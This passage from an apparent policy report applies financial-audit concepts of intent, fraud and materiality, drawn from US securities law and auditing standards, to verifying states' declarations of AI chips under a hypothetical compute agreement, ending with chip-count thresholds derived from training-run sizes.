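A company's auditor can largely treat a theft as dealt with once the accounts show the loss. After a theft of 500 chips, the parties to a chip agreement would still not know who had them, and the chips might be running in the same country and within the limits of the agreement. The parties would need to find the chips even if they were sure that the declarant was innocent.

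### Between accident and intent

Auditing standards divide misstatements into only two categories, intentional and unintentional. US securities law makes finer distinctions, because judges have had to decide how much fault each penalty requires. The table applies these distinctions to an operator whose declaration omits a hall containing 4,000 chips.

| State of mind | How the hall came to be missing | Treatment in US securities law |
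|---|---|---|
| Accident | A database fault dropped the hall, and reasonable checks did not catch it | No fraud, though the company must correct material mistakes |
| Carelessness | Nobody compared the list with the operator's leases, as any competent operator would | Too little for the main anti-fraud rule, enough for some other provisions |
| Recklessness | The manager signed after staff warned him that the database was losing halls | Enough for civil fraud in the federal appeals courts |
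| Willful blindness | The manager suspected that a hall was missing and told staff not to send him the leases | Courts generally treat it like knowledge |
| Intent | The manager deleted the hall from the list | Fraud |

The main anti-fraud rule is Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a small brokerage had taken customers' money for accounts that did not exist. He had forbidden anyone else to open his mail, even when he was away. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that competent auditors would have discovered the mail rule and questioned it. The Supreme Court held that carelessness was not enough for liability, because Section 10(b) requires intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. It did not decide whether recklessness could count. The appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, typically where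 someone departed so far from ordinary care that they must have seen the danger of misleading people.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, can enforce some other provisions without proving intent to deceive. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that this applies to parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act. It also applies to Section 13(b) of the 1934 Act, which requires companies to keep accurate books.

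*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) covers all 1,099 cases of financial misrepresentation in which the SEC took action from 1978 through 2011. Of these, 821 included fraud charges. In the other quarter, regulators acted on false books without alleging fraud. The share of cases that didn't depend on intent may be somewhat higher, because the researchers count any Section 17(a) charge as fraud, including charges under the parts that carelessness can violate.

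A chip agreement could use the same structure. One clause would require each declarant to keep an accurate inventory, and an inaccurate one would breach it whatever the reason. Another clause would prohibit deception and carry heavier consequences. The inspectorate could then demand a correction without first proving that any official knew the inventory was wrong.

The usual test for willful blindness comes from a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the design. The Supreme Court said a person is willfully blind if he believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A reckless person merely knows of a serious risk and goes ahead. An operator that stops metering one of its halls the month before an inspection might be either, and the inspectors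 would have to find out why it stopped.

Biased estimates are harder to classify as error or fraud. Suppose the agreement lets operators deduct failed chips, and the evidence supports any failure rate from 2 to 6 percent. An operator with 100,000 chips deducts 6,000, which is within the range and so isn't a misstatement. But if the operator also chooses the favorable end of the range for chips in transit, chips under repair and the performance of its older models, the choices begin to look deliberate. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider bias when individually reasonable estimates all push the result the same way, or when they jump from one end of the range to the other between years. The IAASB concedes that fraud is difficult to tell from error in estimates.

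American courts look at what the estimator knew. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker omits facts that undercut it. An operator that estimates 6 percent when its own maintenance log records 2 percent would have trouble defending the estimate as sincere.

### How auditors infer intent

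Without a confession or a revealing email, auditors have to infer intent from what people did. One of the more useful clues is how managers respond when an auditor points out a mistake. The PCAOB treats selective correction as a form of bias. Suppose inspectors find five mistakes that overstate an operator's chips and five that understate them. If the operator fixes the overstatements the same day but disputes every understatement, that is some evidence that the understatements were intentional.

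The PCAOB also warns about new adjustments that offset what the auditor found. For example, inspectors might find 1,500 undeclared chips, and a week later the operator says it forgot to remove 1,500 scrapped chips from the list. The operator may be telling the truth, since a search for one mistake often turns up others, but the auditor still has to find out why nobody noticed the scrapped chips earlier.

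Both boards require auditors to compare earlier estimates with what happened afterward. If an operator deducted 6,000 failed chips last year and its repair records now show 2,500 failures, the inspectors should be less willing to accept 6,000 this year. One bad estimate proves little, but an operator that overestimates failures every year either uses a poor method or has a motive to overstate them.

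A misstatement that benefits the declarant is weak evidence of fraud on its own, because many honest mistakes also benefit the person who makes them. Concealment, such as forging a document, is much stronger evidence because it rarely accompanies an honest mistake. The PCAOB's warning signs include missing or altered records, copies where originals should exist, vague or inconsistent answers, unusual delays, and refusals to let auditors see facilities, files or staff.

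Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. The PCAOB points out that a missing contract may be misfiled, a ledger may fail to balance because of an accounting mistake, and an informant may be mistaken or malicious. Military secrecy is another common explanation when the audited party is a state. A company has few good reasons to lock its auditor out of a warehouse, but a government may lock inspectors out of a data hall to keep secret what the chips are computing, even if it declared every chip. Denied access is therefore weaker evidence of fraud by a state than by a company, although it leaves inspectors equally unable to verify the count.

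US courts weigh such explanations against each other. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), investors who sue for securities fraud must allege facts that make an inference of intent at least as compelling as any innocent one. This test applies only to whether a lawsuit may proceed, but inspectors could use the same approach by writing down the best innocent explanation next to the guilty one and asking which each piece of evidence fits better. For example, a forged invoice fits the guilty explanation far better, while a late reply to a letter fits both.

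Auditors also ask whether the conditions for fraud are present. The "fraud triangle", which derives from the criminologist Donald Cressey's research on imprisoned embezzlers in the 1950s, has three parts:

- an incentive or pressure, such as a bonus that depends on the profit figure
- an opportunity, such as weak controls or the power to override them
- a rationalization, such as the thought that next year's sales will make the false number true

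The PCAOB notes that even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure, and that greater pressure makes the fraud easier for them to justify. Auditors can often see incentives and opportunities, but a rationalization may show only indirectly, for example in how managers talk about rules.

A state under a chip cap can easily meet all three conditions of the fraud triangle. It has an incentive if it believes that more computing power means more military or economic power. It has an opportunity if it runs the customs service and the power grid. It can rationalize cheating by telling itself that the other side is surely cheating too. But nearly every state that would sign such an agreement fits this description, including the honest ones. Inspectors can use the triangle to decide where to look, for instance at a company that is close to its quota and keeps its own inventory,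 but they can't use it to determine which states are cheating.

### How researchers sorted errors from irregularities

Accounting researchers have also had to separate error from fraud across large numbers of cases. When a company discovers that its published accounts were wrong, it issues a corrected version, called a restatement. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, compiled a list of 2,705 restatement announcements from January 1997 through June 2006. Researchers often used such lists to study fraud, although many of the companies had only made mistakes.

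In *The Importance of Distinguishing Errors from Irregularities in Restatement Research* (2008), Hennes, Leone and Miller proposed a simple way to separate the two. As Karpoff and colleagues summarize it, a restatement counts as an irregularity, meaning an intentional misstatement, if it meets any one of three criteria:

- the announcement uses some form of the word "fraud" or "irregularity"
- the SEC or the Department of Justice is investigating the matter
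- someone else is investigating it, such as a forensic accounting firm that the company has hired

Everything else counts as an error. In a typical case, the luggage maker Samsonite announced in 2006 that it had miscalculated an allowance for deferred taxes and would correct three years of accounts, which increased its accumulated deficit by $5.7 million. None of the three criteria applied, so the method classifies the restatement as an error.

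Karpoff and colleagues report that the method classifies 73.6 percent of the GAO restatements as errors and 26.4 percent as irregularities. The 2008 study used only the earlier part of the list. Hennes, Leone and Miller explain in *Error and irregularity restatement data* that the restatements from 2002 to 2006 were not available when they began, and that they later classified the full list by the same method.

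Hennes et al. found that fraud-related class actions followed most of the irregularities, while only one lawsuit followed any of the errors. Share prices fell by 14 percent on news of an irregularity and by 2 percent on news of an error. This is decent evidence that the method captures a real difference, but weaker evidence that the difference is intent, because investors and their lawyers were reading the same announcements as the researchers. A company's shares are likely to fall when it announces an "irregularity", whether or not anyone lied.

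How the criteria classify a restatement also depends on what has come out so far. Karpoff and colleagues describe Professional Transportation Group, a trucking company in Georgia that had reported fictitious sales. In May 2000 it restated its earnings for three quarters and blamed staff resignations and a new data-processing system for "certain errors". Anyone classifying the announcement that day would have called it an error. In November the company announced a second restatement, removed its chief executive and filed for bankruptcy. The SEC took its first action almost three years later.

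Regulators charge fraud much less often than the method finds irregularities. According to Karpoff and colleagues, 10.6 percent of the events on the GAO list belong to cases in which the SEC or the Department of Justice alleged financial fraud. The method labeled 26.4 percent as irregularities, though the two percentages may not cover exactly the same years. Some of the difference presumably comes from innocent companies that hired investigators as a precaution. Some is probably fraud that no regulator pursued, since Karpoff and colleagues cite research showing that a company's distance from an SEC office affects which cases the agency takes up.

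The method can't be tested against a fully reliable list of frauds, because even in SEC cases, companies and managers typically neither admit nor deny the allegations. Dechow et al. (2011) therefore write "misstatement" instead of "fraud". *Accounting Restatements*, a study of whether restatements come from malfeasance or incompetence, criticizes researchers for often assuming that managers of struggling companies manipulate their accounts, and for paying less attention to how a company's circumstances produce bad accounting. A struggling company may simply have a weak accounting department.

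An inspectorate couldn't copy the three criteria, because they rely on someone other than the suspect to flag possible fraud. The SEC can investigate an American company against its wishes, but a government decides whether to investigate its own declaration. If it suppressed every inquiry, its misstatements would be listed as honest errors.

### Four chip cases

If a distributor ships 2,000 chips to a cloud company in the last week of December and both companies declare them, the state's total will be 2,000 too high. This double count is almost certainly an error rather than fraud. Both lists contain the same serial numbers, so anyone who sorts them will see the duplication, and under a cap the extra chips only hurt the declarant.

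Overstating a chip count can benefit a state if the first declaration sets a baseline. Suppose each state agrees to cut its chips to 80 percent of the number it first declares. A state with 100,000 chips that declares 105,000 can keep 84,000 instead of 80,000. Inspectors therefore have to know how the agreement uses a number before they can say whom an error in it benefits.

**A convenient reading of an ambiguous definition** The agreement covers chips "marketed for data centers". An operator has 6,000 powerful gaming cards in its server racks but doesn't report them, because the manufacturer markets them to gamers. This reading may be correct. But the PCAOB observes that managers who commit fraud may persuade themselves that an interpretation is merely aggressive rather than indefensible, so the operator's sincerity is weak evidence that the omission was an error rather than fraud.

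Disclosure is stronger evidence of intent. If a note in the declaration mentions the 6,000 cards and explains why they are not in the total, the operator has deceived nobody, and the parties simply disagree about wording. If the operator's lawyers told it that the cards counted and it left them out without saying so, that is fraud. Most real cases would be undisclosed omissions with no legal memo. In those cases, inspectors could check whether the operator reads the definition the same way when that reading works against its interests. If it applied for a subsidy for "data-center AI chips" and included the gaming cards, it evidently knew the definition could be read to include them.

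**Repeated omissions that always favor the declarant.** Over two years, inspectors find eight mistakes in an operator's declarations, and all eight leave chips out. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of eight in a row would be

(1/2)^8 = 1/256, or about 0.4 percent.

Honest mistakes in inventories are probably more often omissions than false entries, because people forget to add new equipment more easily than they list equipment that never arrived. Eight omissions in a row are therefore probably weaker evidence of fraud than they seem. If 80 percent of honest mistakes are omissions, the chance of eight in a row is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent, and it takes 14 in a row to bring the chance below 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent. If one software fault caused all eight, they count as a single mistake. To know what share of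 omissions is normal, the inspectorate would need a record of the mistakes that operators make when nobody suspects them.

An operator's response to the first warning is better evidence of intent than the number of omissions. One factor the PCAOB tells auditors to weigh is whether a misstatement results from managers' continued unwillingness to fix weaknesses in their reporting. If inspectors identified the faulty software after the second omission and the operator kept using it for six more, the operator was at least reckless. If the missing chips are always the newest models, or always in halls that the inspectors haven't visited, deliberate concealment becomes the better explanation.

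Suppose a ministry pays a contractor to run three halls with 30,000 chips and files the contractor's count as its own. The contractor has secretly moved 2,500 of the chips to a customer abroad but still lists their serial numbers in its reports, and the ministry believes the count is correct. The IAASB's definition of fraud includes acts by third parties, so an auditor would treat this as fraud even though the ministry is the victim. An inspectorate should say who committed the fraud, because "fraudulent declaration" alone would suggest that the ministry lied.

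It should also check that the ministry was a victim. The IAASB warns that outsiders may collude with people inside the organization, and a government that wants to hide chips has good reason to let a contractor do it. The inspectors can trace the foreign customer's payments to see whether anyone at the ministry received some of the money. They can also ask what the ministry noticed. If its electricity bills fell by 8 percent when the chips were removed and nobody asked why, it was careless. If an official noticed and cancelled the next site visit, that starts to look like willful blindness.

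### Whose intent counts when the declarant is a state

The IAASB defines fraud as the act of one or more individuals, but a state's declaration passes through hundreds of people, who may not know the same things. Suppose the commerce ministry declares 100,000 chips while the defense ministry runs a secret hall with another 20,000. The official who signs the declaration doesn't know about the hall. If only her belief mattered, any government could deceive its partners and avoid a finding of fraud by choosing a signer who didn't know the truth. But if anyone's knowledge counted, a government could be guilty of fraud because one technician had stolen chips and knew the declaration was wrong.

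American courts have the same difficulty with companies. Some look only at the people who made or approved the statement. Others will infer that the company as a whole meant to deceive, even if the investors can't yet name a guilty person. When *Tellabs* returned to the appeals court in 2008, the court gave the hypothetical example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. An announcement that dramatic would have needed approval from people who knew enough to recognize it as false. The same inference would work for a state that declares 100,000 chips and has 400,000, but not for one that declares 100,000 and has 101,000.

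Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of any state organ counts as conduct of the state, even if the officials exceeded their authority. A contractor's conduct counts if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The defense ministry's secret hall is therefore the state's doing, regardless of what the commerce ministry believed.

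These rules establish who is responsible for a breach, not who intended it. The articles contain no general requirement of intent and leave any such requirement to each treaty. They might even make a state responsible for a customs officer who took a bribe to let chips through, although his government did not intend to deceive anyone.

So the parties would have to write their own rule about intent. A workable rule would attribute a deception to the state if it involved officials with authority over the chips or the declaration. It would also have the inspectorate record the rank of the most senior person who knew. The PCAOB already warns auditors that a misstatement involving senior managers may point to a wider problem, even if the amount is small.

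The rule should also account for when officials learned the truth. The ministry with the dishonest contractor made an error when it filed the first count. If it discovers that 2,500 chips are gone and files the same number again the next year, the second declaration is fraud by the ministry.

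## How financial auditors decide what is material

Auditors ask whether a misstatement is material separately from whether it is honest, because both honest and dishonest misstatements can be enormous or tiny. Materiality depends on the people who read the accounts. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), a misstatement or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions that users base on the financial statements.

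The IAASB means users as a group, so one investor who would sell over a $10 mistake doesn't lower the threshold. Auditors may assume that users know something about business, read the statements with reasonable care, and understand that estimates are uncertain. For a public body, the main users are often legislators and regulators, whose decisions may not be economic. The decisions of the parties to a chip agreement may not be economic either.

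### The reasonable investor

The American test comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC and placed five people on its ten-member board. It then offered its own securities in exchange for all of TSC's assets, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A shareholder sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

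The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury their shareholders in trivial information. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, but not proof that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

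The shareholders already knew from the statement that National owned 34 percent and had five directors on the board, one of whom was National's president. The president's chairmanship added little to this, so the Court refused to call its omission material without a trial. It also said that leaving out the 34 percent stake and the five directors would have been materially misleading as a matter of law. Whether an omission is material therefore depends partly on what else the reader has been told.

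The Court applied the test to uncertain events in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied discussing a merger, and shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. The Court rejected a rule that merger talks become material only when the companies agree on price and structure. It instead considered how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company, which NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes as multiplying probability by magnitude. If a merger would add $20 to a $30 share and has a 20 percent chance of happening, the talks are worth about $4 a share, and most sellers would want to know about them.

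The Court also held that an insignificant fact doesn't become material just because a company falsely denies it. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* explains that in 2011 the Court rejected another fixed rule, proposed by the drug maker Matrixx, that would have required investors to show statistical significance before a court could treat information as material.

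### One company's thresholds

Suppose a listed furniture maker has revenue of $400 million and expects a pre-tax profit of $20 million. Its auditor needs to set thresholds before she starts, because how many invoices she should check depends on how large a mistake she is looking for.

She first chooses a benchmark, the figure she will calculate materiality from. Investors in a listed company tend to watch its profit, so she takes 5 percent of pre-tax profit, or $1 million. The IAASB's examples are this percentage for a manufacturer and 1 percent of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organization. One percent of the furniture maker's revenue would be $4 million, four times the amount she gets from profit.

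Profit is also an unstable benchmark. If a factory fire cut the company's profit to $2 million for one year, 5 percent would be only $100,000. The IAASB allows the auditor to use the profit of a normal year instead.

| Threshold | Amount | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | $1,000,000 | Judging whether the misstatements that remain make the accounts materially wrong |
| Performance materiality | $750,000 | Deciding how much to test |
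| Clearly trivial | $50,000 | Deciding which differences to leave off her list of misstatements |

The standards don't prescribe a percentage for performance materiality. Her 75 percent is within the 50 to 90 percent range in large audit firms' manuals, according to research cited in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019).

Auditors set performance materiality below overall materiality because smaller misstatements can add up to a material one. If an auditor designed her tests to catch only misstatements of $1 million or more, the tests could miss a $900,000 overstatement of inventory and an $800,000 overstatement of customers' debts, which total $1.7 million. Tests designed to catch misstatements of $750,000 or more should catch both. Those tests could still miss two misstatements of $600,000 each, so if last year's audit turned up many mistakes, she might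 lower the threshold to $500,000 and test more.

The PCAOB calls this working threshold "tolerable misstatement". Under its *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), since renumbered AS 2105, auditors must consider the cause and size of earlier misstatements when they set it. If a company has several sites, the threshold for each must be below materiality for the whole company.

The "clearly trivial" threshold is much lower because, as the Financial Reporting Council stresses, "clearly trivial" doesn't mean "not material". It covers only differences that would be inconsequential even when added together. The auditor can ignore a $30,000 invoice that a clerk posted to the wrong month. She adds a $200,000 mistake to the list, although it is only a fifth of materiality, and she also adds anything she is unsure about.

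By the end of the audit, the auditor has found three misstatements that all make profit look too high:

- $450,000 of sales that the company recorded too early
- $300,000 missing from the estimated cost of warranty repairs
- $200,000 of inventory that staff counted twice

The total of $950,000 is below materiality, but only $50,000 is left for anything her tests missed. When the total gets this close, the Financial Reporting Council requires auditors to consider whether their plan needs to change. She also has to ask management to correct all three misstatements. If management corrects only the early sales, $500,000 in misstatements remains, and she must find out why it refused to correct the rest.

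Before she reaches a conclusion, she checks whether $1 million is still the right threshold. If profit for the year was $12 million, a 5 percent threshold would be $600,000, and the remaining $500,000 would be uncomfortably close to it.

The auditor can also set a lower threshold for particular items. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) gives directors' pay and transactions with related parties as examples, because readers of the accounts may care about smaller amounts in these items. A $200,000 mistake in the company's payments to a director's brother could matter to them even if a mistake of the same size in its timber costs did not.

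### Why 5 percent is only a starting point

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company whose mistakes overstate its net income by 4 percent. Its managers and auditor decide that the mistakes are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent. The SEC's staff disagree. They accept using a 5 percent threshold as an initial step, but say that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin sets out the staff's interpretation and is not a rule of the Commission.

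It lists nine considerations that can make a small misstatement material. The table applies them to the furniture maker, with a separate case in each row.

| Consideration | A small misstatement that could be material |
|---|---|
| Precision | The bank balance is wrong by $300,000, although anyone could read the exact figure on a statement |
| Trend | An extra $300,000 turns a slight fall in profit into a tenth year of growth |
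| Analysts' expectations | An extra $200,000 adds the last cent per share that analysts expected |
| Loss or profit | In a bad year, an extra $300,000 turns a $100,000 loss into a $200,000 profit |
| Important part of the business | Sales are $400,000 too high in the online shop, which managers call the company's future |
| Regulation | The company's small insurance subsidiary is $100,000 short of the capital it must hold, and the accounts hide this |
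| Loan terms | The bank can demand repayment if profit is below $20 million, and the true profit is $19.9 million |
| Managers' pay | An extra $100,000 brings profit up to the level at which managers receive a bonus |
| Unlawful transactions | The accounts list a $40,000 bribe as a consulting fee |

In most of these cases, a small difference has a large consequence. The bank cares a great deal whether profit is $19.9 million or $20 million, but not much whether it is $24 million or $24.1 million. A cap on chips would make small differences matter in the same way near the limit.

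Precision also matters because honest people could disagree by $300,000 about next year's warranty repairs, but not about a bank balance. The bribe is below the auditor's $50,000 limit for trivial differences, but she can't ignore it because a difference must also be trivial in its nature and circumstances.

The Financial Reporting Council, which has a list similar to the SEC's, says that a misstatement isn't necessarily material just because one of these considerations applies. Its list also includes cases that the SEC's lacks, such as a wrong accounting policy that has little effect this year but will probably have a large one later.

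The list is more useful for judging misstatements than for finding them. Both the IAASB and the PCAOB accept that it isn't practical for auditors to design tests for misstatements that matter only because of their nature. An auditor who designs tests to detect misstatements of $750,000 will probably find a $40,000 bribe only by luck, or because something else made her suspicious.

### Small misstatements made on purpose

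Suppose a sales manager invents $150,000 of orders, less than 1 percent of the furniture maker's profit. According to the SEC staff, his intent doesn't make the misstatement material, but it can be significant evidence of materiality, because he presumably thought the inflated figures would matter to readers of the accounts. That inference would fail if he only wanted to win an internal sales contest that no investor had heard of.

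Even if the $150,000 is immaterial, recording it can be unlawful, because the duty to keep accurate books under Section 13(b) has no materiality threshold. The books must be accurate "in reasonable detail", which means enough detail to satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. In judging what is reasonable, the SEC's staff consider how the misstatement arose, how significant it is, how clear the accounting rule was, and what a correction would cost. A company doesn't have to spend thousands of dollars to fix a mistake of a few hundred, and small slips in its ordinary systems generally don't break the law. But the staff think it is unlikely ever to be reasonable for senior managers to leave a known mistake uncorrected in order to manage reported profit.

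As with any suspected fraud, the auditor also has to reconsider the rest of the audit and may need to test more or even consider resigning.

### Judging misstatements singly and together

Auditors look at each misstatement separately before they add them up, because a total can hide a serious mistake. If the furniture maker overstates its revenue and expenses by $30 million each, its profit is correct, but an investor would be badly misled about how much furniture it sells. The SEC's staff and the Financial Reporting Council both use an example like this to explain why one misstatement generally can't cancel another that is material.

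Offsetting smaller misstatements within the same account can be acceptable if the auditor first considers what else might be wrong there. The SEC's staff urge particular care when one of the offsetting misstatements is in an estimated amount. If the bank balance is $300,000 too high and the provision for warranty repairs also seems $300,000 too high, their opposite effects on profit may not cancel, because the bank error is certain but the warranty error might turn out to be $100,000 or nothing.

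Small misstatements can also build up over the years. Suppose the company overstates its inventory by another $300,000 each year. In the fifth year this adds only 1.5 percent to a $20 million profit, but by then inventory is overstated by $1.5 million, or 7.5 percent of profit. As Acito and colleagues explain, the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* requires companies to measure such errors both ways. Otherwise they could ignore the yearly amount until the accumulated error was too large to remove without anyone noticing. Removing the full $1.5 million in the sixth year would make that year's profit 7.5 percent too low, so materiality also affects how a company may correct an old mistake.

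### What companies call immaterial

A company that considers an error in its past accounts immaterial can correct it without formally warning investors not to rely on those accounts. SEC staff sometimes write to ask how the company decided the error was immaterial, and the SEC later publishes the letters. Acito and colleagues started with 2,748 corrections that US companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015 for errors they had treated as immaterial. SEC staff had asked for a materiality analysis in 116 of these cases, and 108 of those were available to study.

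Many of the errors were well above 5 percent of earnings. In the 76 cases where the company compared its error with earnings, the median error in the worst-affected period was 23.7 percent of earnings. Three-quarters of these companies reported a worst case above 7.9 percent. The researchers also examined 154 misstated quarters and years in 29 cases where companies had revised the earlier figures. The error exceeded 5 percent of earnings in 78 of the 154 periods, or 51 percent.

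This is surprising because the manuals of six of the eight largest audit firms direct auditors to 5 percent of pre-tax income, some as a firm rule and others as a recommendation or the normal choice. But those manuals mainly govern the threshold for a whole audit, while the letters concern particular errors already found. Auditors' own thresholds also vary. According to Acito and colleagues, *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, a study of the amounts that the eight largest firms submitted to the PCAOB, found significant variation around 5 percent.

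Unusually low earnings account for about half of the 78 periods above 5 percent. An error of $300,000 is 1.5 percent of the furniture maker's profit in a normal year, but 30 percent in a year when it earns only $1 million. Companies argued that an unusually low base inflated the percentage for 69 quarters or years, nearly always citing earnings and occasionally cash flow.

Acito and colleagues tested the argument by comparing each supposedly low figure with the company's average over the previous three years. In 15 of the 69 periods, the figure was at or above that average. In three of those 15, the company was close to breaking even, which the SEC accepts as a mitigating circumstance. The claims for the other 12 periods, 17 percent of the total, looked suspect.

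An old average could mislead if a company is growing quickly, so the researchers repeated the test using the periods immediately before and after. This time 18 of the 69 claims, or 26 percent, looked suspect. The SEC's staff had challenged none of the 69.

The companies don't seem to have hidden their worst figures, since the errors in the periods they left out of their analyses were about as large as those in the periods they included. They addressed all nine of the SEC's considerations in only 52 percent of cases, and most often left out whether the item could be measured precisely. In 41 percent of cases, the company admitted that at least one consideration counted against it and still called the error immaterial.

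The SEC's staff challenged 17 of the 108 analyses, and in seven of those they disagreed outright that the error was immaterial. They were more likely to challenge a company that had admitted a problem under the nine considerations. This could make it safer for companies not to admit problems, though 17 challenges are too few to be sure. In three of the seven disagreements, the staff never accepted the company's conclusion. One of those three companies declined to file the formal warning the staff requested, and the SEC took no further action.

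These 108 cases are not typical. The staff tended to ask about larger errors, which averaged 4.6 percent of a typical year's earnings, compared with 2.9 percent for errors they didn't ask about. Companies may also have improved their analyses after the letter arrived. The study is good evidence that companies and regulators treat 5 percent as flexible in difficult cases, but it can't show how often companies misuse that flexibility across all their errors.

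### Judgment or a fixed line

The main criticism of flexible judgment is that it lets companies excuse mistakes they would rather not correct. The board that writes US accounting standards has said that only people with all the facts can properly judge materiality. In practice those people are usually the managers, who would also have to admit the mistake. In *Assessing Materiality* (2022), Paul Munter of the SEC sensibly told companies and auditors to put their biases aside, but this advice doesn't change their incentives.

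Acito and colleagues' findings give the criticism some support. Besides the suspect claims about low earnings, they found companies applying a 5 percent limit to whichever total was at hand. Many accounting errors change earnings and assets by a similar number of dollars, but at the median values in their sample, 5 percent of earnings is $3 million and 5 percent of assets is $84 million.

Auditors also seem more forgiving about past years. When companies corrected an error in the current year's accounts, it exceeded 5 percent of earnings in 12.6 percent of those years, compared with 25.9 percent when they revised earlier years instead.

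The usual reply is that a fixed line would invite misstatements just below it. If everyone knew that errors under 5 percent were acceptable, the furniture maker's managers could add $990,000 to its profit every year without consequences. The year before the SEC's staff wrote their 1999 bulletin, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt raised concerns that managers were using rules of thumb to hide small errors that investors might care about.

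The reply is convincing for errors below 5 percent, but the criticism is mostly about larger errors. The SEC's bulletin explains how a small error can be material but doesn't discuss whether a large one can be immaterial. Companies in the study used judgment to excuse large errors, a practice that SEC officials had accepted in speeches but not in formal policy.

A rule could treat every error above a fixed threshold as material and leave smaller errors to the auditor's judgment. Managers would gain nothing by keeping errors just under the threshold, because an auditor could still find them material. Managers also could no longer argue that an error of 20 percent is immaterial.

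Such a rule works poorly when profit is close to zero, because even a harmless mistake can then exceed 5 percent of it. Companies would need a steadier benchmark, such as average profit over three years, and would have to choose it before anyone found an error. A large country's chip count is unlikely to fall close to zero from one year to the next, so this problem would be smaller in a compute audit.

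## Setting materiality thresholds for AI chips

An auditor sets materiality by asking what readers use the accounts for, and an inspectorate would have to ask the same about a chip declaration. The declaration's main readers would be the other governments in the agreement, which would use it to decide whether to keep observing their own limits. They would probably forgive a rival for miscounting 200 chips, but would be much less likely to forgive it for hiding enough chips to train a model that the agreement restricts.

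The right threshold therefore depends on the agreement. If states only promise to publish their totals, readers who want a rough picture could accept an error of several percent. If the agreement caps the number of chips, any excess is a breach, though a government might respond to an excess of 500 with a letter and to an excess of 50,000 by withdrawing from the agreement. If it requires supervision of large training runs, readers need to know whether the undeclared chips would be enough for a secret one.

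An agreement might require supervision of every training run of 10^26 operations or more, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. That threshold has a precedent in the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of models that took more than 10^26 operations to develop (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*). The US government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 with a new export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

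### The trouble with 5 percent

Since auditors often start from 5 percent of profit, the obvious threshold for chips is 5 percent of what the declarant holds. A state that declares 100,000 chips could then be wrong by 5,000 before the mistake became material, and one that declares 5 million could be wrong by 250,000.

Suppose that each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and that training uses 40 percent of this speed on average because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip performs

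10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

In one quarter, the smaller state's 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of a run that needs supervision. The larger state's 250,000 chips would perform 7.8 × 10^26, enough for seven such runs. The state with the most chips, probably the one its rivals worry about most, therefore gets the largest allowance.

The base for a materiality threshold should be the amount of compute that would make a violation possible, rather than the declarant's total number of chips. Percentages of a company's profit work better for investors than percentages of a chip stock would for a rival government. An investor's stake grows and shrinks with the company, so an error of 5 percent of profit distorts the value of a share about equally in a small firm and a large one. A rival government owns no share of the declarant's chips and cares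 what the hidden ones can do, and 10,000 hidden chips can do the same work in a large country as in a small one.

### A threshold derived from a training run

The number of hidden chips that a violation requires is

N = C ÷ (s × u × t),

where C is the size of the run in operations, s is the chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves, and t is the time in seconds. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days, or about 7,900 for a year.

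Choosing between 90 days and a year means guessing how long a hidden cluster could run before anyone found it. If states file declarations annually, anyone who hides a cluster from one inspection may not be caught until the next, so a year seems reasonable and 7,900 undeclared chips would be material. An inspectorate that could reliably find a hidden cluster within 90 days could set the threshold at 32,000 chips.

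The inspectorate also needs a lower working threshold for planning its tests, like performance materiality in a financial audit. The furniture maker's auditor set hers at 75 percent of materiality. An inspectorate should probably go lower, because a state hiding chips would keep each hidden stock just under the limit, while honest clerks don't arrange their mistakes that way. Setting the threshold at half the material amount of 7,900 chips would make it about 4,000. Two hidden stocks of that size would roughly equal the material amount and three would exceed it, so inspectors who suspect more than two hiding places have to look for smaller stocks.

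| Assumption changed | Material number of chips | Working threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (10^26 operations, 10^15 per second, 40% utilization, one year) | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| The run is 10^25 operations | 790 | 400 |
| The cluster stays hidden for 90 days | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| The cluster stays hidden for two years | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Utilization is 30% | 10,600 | 5,300 |
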